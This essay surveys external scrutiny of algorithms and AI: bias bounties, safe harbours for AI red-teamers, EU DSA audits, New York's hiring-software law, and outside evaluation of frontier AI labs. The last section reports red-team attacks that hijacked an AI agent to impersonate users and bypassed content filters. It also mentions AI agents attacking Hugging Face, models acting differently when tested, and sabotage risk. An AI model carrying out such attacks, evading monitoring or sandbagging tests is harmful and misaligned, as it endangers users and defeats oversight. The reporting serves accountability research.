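This evidence may not transfer well to AI, where a known fault may have no available fix. Twitter's bias bounty also shows that a contest can produce findings without a fix.

In 2020 users noticed that the algorithm Twitter used to crop image previews seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. Twitter ran its own tests and published the results in May 2021, reporting that the algorithm favoured women 8% of the time and white people 4% of the time. That month it also began showing more photographs uncropped, as it explains in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

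The bounty ran afterwards, from 30 July to 6 August 2021. The winner received $3,500 for showing that the algorithm preferred younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. According to TechSpot's *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, this result was limited because the backgrounds of the photographs varied and one person had judged how young or feminine each face looked. The contest also exposed possible harms to elderly people, disabled people and users of Arabic, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

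The findings came too late to have caused the main fix, which followed users' complaints and Twitter's own tests. The contest, whose five winners shared $7,000, was also fairly safe for the company. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant, and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the algorithm that ranked posts or chose advertisements would have been a more serious test of Twitter's willingness to hear bad news.

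A good measure of what a bounty programme achieves would include the number of valid reports, the share that led to a fix and the time each fix took. The total paid out is a poor measure, because a company that pays out a lot may have more flaws in its systems than its competitors do, or it may have more generous rules.

### Protection for people who test AI

AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but safety researchers often have to try. Vaccaro and colleagues raised the same problem with online platforms' terms of service in 2015. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

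A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers under contract, anti-hacking or copyright law, though the company can't protect them from criminal prosecution. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer an independent appeal to anyone whose account it suspends by mistake.

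People with bad intentions might pretend to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who harmed users or failed to report a fault promptly would not qualify. Longpre and colleagues also object to companies making this judgement alone. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow every rule and still not know whether the protection applied.

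The evidence that AI companies deter research is mostly informal. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the main public example, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, after tests showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material.

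Longpre and colleagues' other evidence comes from conversations among themselves and with peers. Some researchers had delayed studies, chosen less sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that this sample excludes people who never started such research, so it could understate the problem, but the participants also had a personal interest in better protection. The paper also reports that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. The accounts show that some researchers have been cautious for understandable reasons, but not how much research AI companies have prevented.

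An early draft of the proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025, however, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven major developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection.

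*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found the same gap in a wider survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies. Only 46 vendors, or 17%, took steps to encourage reports of AI faults, and some of these accepted the reports through a separate channel but offered no reward. Most commonly, vendors left an existing security policy unchanged. Others explicitly excluded AI faults or had no published policy. These figures measure how many companies invite reports, not how many act on them, which is harder to find out.

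*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 researchers, proposes a broader system. It recommends that AI companies offer safe harbours and that a central service pass reports to every developer a fault might affect, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection. At present, researchers who find a fault might tell only one company, or nobody.

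The case for a central reporting service is strong because different models often share weaknesses. For example, the same near-gibberish strings worked on both GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a private report to either developer would have left the other exposed. A central service could also record which companies fixed a flaw and how long they took, which a slow company has little reason to publish itself.

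## What has happened where the law requires audits and access?

A company can close a voluntary programme at any time, as Twitter did with its free API. The EU and New York City have tried to remove that choice by law. The DSA puts its strictest duties on the largest platforms and search engines, those that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces those duties itself. In August 2026 it added Reddit, the games platform Roblox, and ChatGPT (as a search engine), according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

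### How the yearly audit works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of these companies has to arrange an audit of itself every year:

1. The company chooses an audit firm and pays it. The firm can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, take a fee that depends on the result, or stay in the job for more than ten years running.
2. The company opens its data and premises to the firm. The firm checks every duty that applies, from the form for reporting illegal posts to the company's own assessment of "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections.
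3. For each duty, the firm gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it lacks the evidence to decide, it issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion.
4. After a negative or commented opinion, the firm recommends changes and, where applicable, a deadline.
5. Within a month, the company writes an implementation report. It accepts each recommendation or explains why not and what it will do instead.
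6. The company sends both reports to the Commission and later publishes them without the confidential parts.

The law makes this commissioned audit compulsory. A negative opinion brings no penalty by itself. Only the Commission can fine a company, by up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it must first establish the breach through its own investigation.

### What the auditors concluded

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares this first round with the second, a year later. KPMG has an interest in the system it describes, since its clients in the first round included TikTok and Amazon's store.

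| Opinion on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much harsher because one failed duty normally makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round, 19 of 23 services failed overall.

These percentages leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the first-round results for all 19 services. These add up to 1,063 duties met, 93 partly met, 39 not met and 110 (about one in twelve) with no opinion. KPMG's 11% fits these totals only if the partly met duties count as negative. A negative opinion can therefore mean anything from a gap in a published report to a complete failure.

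Some of the findings required detailed checking. Deloitte recalculated figures that the clothing retailer Zalando had published, using Zalando's own methods and internal data, and got different numbers. Deloitte also found errors in Booking.com's published count of government orders about illegal or unsafe products. Booking.com met 33 of the 80 duties that applied to it, failed 17, and kept too few reliable records for Deloitte to judge the other 30.

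It is harder to say whether the platforms improved between the two rounds. Four of the services in the second round were new to it, and Wikipedia's results are a stronger reason for caution. Wikipedia met all 77 of its duties in the first round, then had the highest share of negative opinions in the second, at 23%, with the same auditor. It can hardly have become that much worse in a year, so the auditor probably changed its approach. If one auditor can do that, higher scores for the other services may not show that they improved.

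### Different tests for the same duty

Platforms that offer more than one kind of feed must let users switch between them easily. Srba compared how auditors checked this on four platforms. At YouTube, EY looked at the recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach. At TikTok, KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the audit period. Srba found that TikTok tended to get negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones on no stronger evidence. Readers who compared only the conclusions would therefore think worse of TikTok because its auditor was more open about the limits of its evidence.

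The law leaves many of its terms undefined, and the auditors mostly let the companies they audit define them. For example, the switch between feeds has to be "directly and easily accessible". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* describes how the companies interpreted this phrase. Pinterest took it to mean a pop-up on the home page and a choice that takes one click. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, took "easily accessible" to mean "available to all users", which does not cover how easy the setting is to find.

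Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta even ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. EY copied the text of the law into its report as the test, adding Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Meta starts suspending people at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient. But people outside Meta couldn't object to the threshold until the audit made it public, so even a limited audit can give critics useful information.

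The auditors also avoided judging the platforms' algorithms, the part that worries people most. EY wrote in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. In the second round no platform received a negative opinion on recommender systems, but those opinions cover only whether a platform explains its system and offers a feed without profiling, not what the system recommends.

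Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned before the first reports came out that traditional auditors' habits could weaken the law in this way. The audit firms have a partial excuse, because the rules require "reasonable assurance", meaning an auditor has to state positively that a platform meets a duty, and there were no benchmarks for duties as vague as reducing risks to public debate. That explains why auditors avoided judging whether a platform's risk assessment was right, but not why they did so little hands-on testing of ordinary features. For example, campaigners had complained that Facebook's feed without profiling didn't stay switched on, and EY's report does not mention the problem.

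### X and its two auditors

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on four platforms' main risk duties because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. The auditors' trade group had advised its members to withhold an opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows this. The practice also means that the public learns least from the audits of platforms that regulators already suspect.

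X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not belong to the group and judged X anyway. It found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks, and it was the only auditor in the round to give negative opinions on those duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X refused to carry out the recommendations on risk, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, which does belong to the group and gave no opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

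X had nine negative opinions in the first round and none on any individual duty in the second. For the risk duties at least, the auditor had stopped giving verdicts, so the drop there isn't evidence of progress. X alone can't account for the fall in negative opinions across all platforms, since removing its nine would lower the first-round figure only from 11% to about 10%. The case matters more as a warning about incentives, because a company that can replace a critical auditor has a way to avoid the next critical report. Experiments in other industries have tested what happens when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor.

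FTI was less strict about researchers' access to data. After reviewing X's internal processes, it concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and on 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency duties, including the duty to provide this access. Researchers who had applied to X for data could have told FTI about the problems with access.

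### What platforms changed

The audit regime has a built-in re-test, which most uninvited audits lack. An audit firm that returns the next year can check whether the company carried out last year's recommendations. Google (2025) published an audit of its Play app store with a separate category for faults that Google had since fixed, either under its implementation report or during the audit period, so an outsider can at least match these fixes to specific findings.

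Most of the documented fixes are administrative. According to KPMG's comparison, platforms added contact points for users, supported more languages and filled gaps in their content moderation reports. Negative audit opinions on the basic moderation report fell from 31% to 22%. But negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG adds that there is little evidence so far that the platforms' corrections in this area last.

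The bigger product changes can't be traced to audits. Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, which goes further than the law requires. Meta did so before its first audit report came out, so the legal ban is a better explanation than the audit. TikTok also acted before the first audit reports when it withdrew TikTok Lite Rewards, a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, from the EU. The Commission had objected that TikTok launched the scheme without assessing the risks.

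The Commission has moved slowly, though. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the company and one with the fine for X.

There is little independent evidence on whether the services became safer. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' first and second risk reports on elections and public debate and found no meaningful change in how the platforms described or dealt with the threats. Liberties was comparing documents and wanted its own recommendations adopted, but its finding does suggest that a year of audits changed little in this area. A third round of reports is now out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of all the reports, which should make it easier to see which faults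 recur.

So far, the audit regime has reliably produced reports and led to some small fixes, but the only measured improvement is in the auditors' own opinions.

### How researchers get data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes of their own to platform data. One covers public data, such as posts anyone can see. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which should give them access without undue delay if they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe, and are studying systemic risks in the EU. Most platforms meet this duty by offering a research API.

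The other route covers data that the public can't see, such as records of how a recommender system behaved. The platform doesn't get to pick the researchers:

1. A researcher at a university or other research organisation applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the decision, and for many of the largest American companies that country is Ireland.
2. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, funding, security plans and need for the data. If satisfied, it grants the status of "vetted researcher" and sends the platform a formal request.
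3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it has to propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge.

Researchers have been able to use the second route only since the end of October 2025, so nearly all the evidence concerns public data.

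On that first route, the platform decides who qualifies, and researchers have complained of long waits and unexplained rejections. Some platforms turned down projects because the work would not *exclusively* serve the study of systemic risks in the EU, and some asked to see drafts before publication. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) collects these complaints from earlier work, including a status report for the Commission. The complaints show how applications fail but don't establish how often this happens.

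### What the research tools leave out

Bekavac and Mayer then tested what data researchers receive once a platform has granted them access. They ran one automated account on TikTok from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and one on Instagram in January and February 2025, around the German election. The accounts mostly watched political content, and the software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, which yielded more than 4,000 posts. Bekavac and Mayer looked up the same posts through the official research tools and found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

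The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects an old rule that gave researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the posts in their dataset each version of the rule would hide.

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Earlier rule | 49.35% |
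| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

This is one of the clearest improvements under the DSA, although it improved a research tool, not Instagram itself. Legal pressure probably helped. In October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on access, and Meta's latest change came less than three weeks later. Meta must have started work on that change before the announcement, and the first and larger cut came a year earlier, but the legal duty to provide access was in force throughout.

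TikTok's missing quarter seems to have a different cause. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the posts again in March 2025, about 23% had disappeared from TikTok itself because they had been deleted or made private. A research tool that returned those posts would override the wishes of people who had taken them down. Still, the gap is a serious problem for researchers who study harmful content, because the posts that moderators remove are the ones they most want to see. In most of the checks, at least a third of the vanished posts had already passed 100,000 plays.

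Other gaps are the platforms' choice. The research tools exclude livestreams and Instagram Stories, which vanish after a day. Posts from new Instagram accounts can take four days to appear. The tools also return only part of the information attached to each post. For one example post, they returned 100 of the 236 data fields that Instagram sent to the browser, and in an earlier comparison for TikTok, 32 of 186. Many of the missing fields may be useless, but the names of some suggest that they record warnings, fact-checks or limits on sharing, which a researcher would need to find out whether a platform acted against a harmful post.

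Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week. One of the test accounts saw 200 to 300 posts a day in about an hour of browsing, so if each post takes a query, a researcher can't follow one such user for a full week. The weekly limit on comments is 500,000, and the most popular post in the sample had 3.2 million.

The study followed only two accounts with a strong interest in politics, so the percentages would differ for other users. But the rules behind those percentages apply to every researcher. None of this appeared in the official audits. KPMG counted no negative opinions on researcher access in the second round, and noted that auditors had done little testing and often held back because of investigations.

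### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The DSA forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested whether TikTok obeys this rule. They created pairs of automated accounts in Germany. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The accounts spent a day searching for and liking videos on their topic, then watched TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025.

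TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos, and an AI model labelled 1,346 of them as advertising. In a sample checked by humans, the model agreed with the checkers on about nine in ten videos. The researchers separated formal ads, which a company pays TikTok to show, from videos in which a creator or brand promotes a product without paying TikTok. To measure profiling, they took the share of ads that matched a user's interest and subtracted the share of ads on the same topic shown to users of the same age with other interests.

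TikTok seemed to follow the law on formal ads. The fitness fan who was a minor saw none, while the adult saw 301. The three minors saw 28 formal ads in total, which did not consistently match their interests.

The other promotional videos matched the minors' interests very closely. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of the 148 videos (91.9%) were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors, a profiling effect of 86 percentage points. The effect was 84 points for fitness and 93 for gaming, compared with 10 to 16 points for the formal ads that adults saw.

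Solarova and colleagues conclude that the ban misses most of the advertising that reaches minors, because the DSA defines an advertisement as something that someone pays the platform to promote. This reading of the law seems right, but the comparison with formal ads is less convincing as evidence that TikTok targets minors. The recommender system probably treats an unlabelled promotional video like any other beauty video, and it had learned that this user liked beauty videos. Adults also got promotions that closely matched their interests. A fairer baseline would be the share of *ordinary* videos in the same feed that matched the user's interest. If that was also around 90%, the advertising got no special treatment, although the teenager would still have seen just as much of it.

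The study's findings on labels are more damaging. Platforms must give creators a way to mark a video as commercial. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight platforms popular with influencers, found that the official auditors had passed all of them on this duty. The auditors checked whether the tool existed, not whether creators used it. TikTok has such a tool, but the study found that creators had used it on only 14 of the 237 promotional videos that the minors saw.

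The study used three pairs of new accounts on one website in one country, so the exact numbers won't apply to every teenager. But the contrast between formal ads and the rest is so large that this hardly affects the main point. The DSA doesn't require TikTok to fix what the study found, so any change would have to come from lawmakers or from TikTok voluntarily. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its purpose and to make platforms responsible for missing labels.

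### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software in advance.

The audit is much narrower than a DSA audit. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor doesn't have to examine age or disability, or whether the tool picks good employees. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law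 144, though it might well lose a case under ordinary discrimination law.

Few employers have published audit summaries or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 summaries and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human. An employer whose recruiters glance at each score before deciding can argue that the rules don't cover its tool. Some employers may have posted a summary where no applicant would find it, and some are surely breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell these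 cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The city can demand information from employers, so it could have investigated their silence. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

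One would expect few complaints here. Applicants can't complain that software rejected them if they never learn that it did, and the employer who is supposed to notify them may be ignoring the law.

The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission decides which platforms are covered and publishes the list. When one of them fails to post an audit, anyone can see that, as KPMG could in December 2025 with the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX. New York could get much of the same benefit by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Most employers in the study hadn't even produced a public report. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether the selection rates for women or minority applicants have changed since 2023.

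## What has outside evaluation changed at frontier AI companies?

Outside evaluators of the most capable AI models have so far worked mostly by agreement with the developers, much as the academics did at Facebook. Some of their findings led to quick fixes. Others improved a company's risk assessment or put a disagreement on the record, and it is harder to tell whether those made anything safer.

### Faults that companies fixed

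Brundage and colleagues cite the best evidence, which comes from government tests that UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran before products came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic described some of this work in September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other defences kept the flaws from being exploited. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI model. About half the time, they could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

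The outsiders' contribution is unusually clear here because the company's engineers had judged the flaws harmless and would probably have left them alone. The quick repair is less surprising, since both flaws were in ordinary software, which engineers know how to patch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. Its testers began in May 2025, with access that included prototype safeguards and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. At Anthropic, government testers found an attack that got many kinds of harmful request past the company's filters, and Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of just blocking that attack.

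Most of the platform audits described earlier did not lead to a specific fix by the company. The evidence from re-testing is weak. OpenAI gave a success rate for the hijacking attack before the repair, but a rate for the same attack and some close variants afterwards would be much better evidence that the repair worked. The companies also chose which faults to describe, so the share of reports that led to no change is unknown.

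These results did not secure the testers' access, either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stein and colleagues had wanted the law to guarantee access for this reason.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer filters switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

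OpenAI responded by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had just released. It must have been finishing GPT-5 while the tests were running, so the exchange probably contributed little to those improvements. Rivals have the skills to test each other's models well and a strong incentive to find flaws. But each is also about to be the subject of the other's published report, which is a reason to soften its criticism. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that the companies have considered another round.

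The nonprofit evaluator METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

### Reviews of a company's risk assessment

An evaluator can also check a company's reasoning about risk instead of attacking the model. OpenAI asked for this kind of review before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, so OpenAI can't take it back if it proves dangerous. To estimate the worst case, the company trained a copy to be as harmful as possible. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside reviewers criticised early drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others.

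The documented change was to the test, not the model. It was still useful, because a half-hearted attempt to make a copy of the model dangerous would have made the release look safer than it was. Re-testing is also unusually easy here because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment on the published weights, although a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

METR did a similar review for Anthropic in 2025, assessing the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR looked at Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and information on how people were using the models. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their Assurance Levels. Such a review gives readers a reason to believe the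 company's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the model improved.

A year later, METR went much further with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose AI builds better AI could produce dangerous models sooner than anyone has prepared for. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

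METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Progress that used to take a year might now take about eleven months at the low end of that range, or about four at the high end. The public report omits most of the evidence that would help a reader choose between these figures, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject.

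METR could still state its main conclusions freely, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have left this out.

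The most visible effect so far has been outside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about self-improving AI and led to calls for new regulation.

### How most evaluators worked

These cases are unusual. As of December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field, most evaluators had the same access as any customer. A few could test a model before its launch, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of outside government consisted of some internal documents, some of the model's written reasoning, a version of the model that did not refuse requests, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

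Some obstacles to rigorous work were mundane. Companies capped the number of queries an evaluator could send, updated models in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were overloaded, without telling anyone. They often wouldn't promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of future training, and a model trained on those questions can pass the next test without being any safer. Evaluators also had far less computing power than the companies' own safety teams.

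Developers usually describe outside tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, but many cards left out the methods. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. The contracts with testers were confidential, so readers couldn't check whether the company had limited what the testers could examine or publish.

Evaluators' independence was weak because they relied on the developers' goodwill and some received money from them. Coverage was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside pre-release tests of Chinese models.

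By late 2026, evaluators' access had improved a great deal in a few places. METR, for example, conducted about 15 interviews at Anthropic. Some evaluators had also become more open about their working conditions. They follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Independence has changed least, because a developer can still decide which evaluators get access, for how long and to what.

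### The offer of a desk inside the company

In September 2026 the companies offered outside evaluators much more access. OpenAI's autonomous systems had alarmed the field by attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in response.

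The case for embedded evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And models can behave differently when they recognise a test or, as Zhong and colleagues found, a particular tester. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI, and it has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing seems right.

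Critics doubted that embedding auditors in companies would produce candid reports. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Chiodo also thought that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But the conversations auditors need are also how those friendships start. Rotating the auditors, or having a second team outside the company check their conclusions, might help.

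On 18 September the evaluators set out their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. The letter asks for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent. A frontier AI company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
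- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. A company should have only a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding should survive them.
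- Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and talk to employees one to one.

OpenAI published its preferences four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication, as in computer security. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

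The pilots are small. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception.

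| What the letter asks for | What Transluce gets at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The same access as senior risk staff | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; selected tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| No payment that depends on findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks |
| Independence from the company | Editorial control of the report, but OpenAI approves which staff may take part |
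| Publication with limited redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Direct contact with the board | The board's safety committee gets the full report, and Transluce can go to it with complaints |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious gap. Apollo Research's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release, and Transluce has to leave results about those risks out of its public report. The board's committee will see them, so a finding could still lead to a fix, but the public won't be able to tell whether it did.

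Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Other researchers told NPR the same about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

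Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September promise. Both judgements seem fair. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions, information that earlier system cards rarely included.

### Who controls publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

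*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over these publications until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to conclude and publish, but that a newcomer's reports need its approval while the firm is still getting to know the models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually takes out secret details, it said, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts were large.

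The companies' main worry is that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, for instance, drew on information that any competitor would want.

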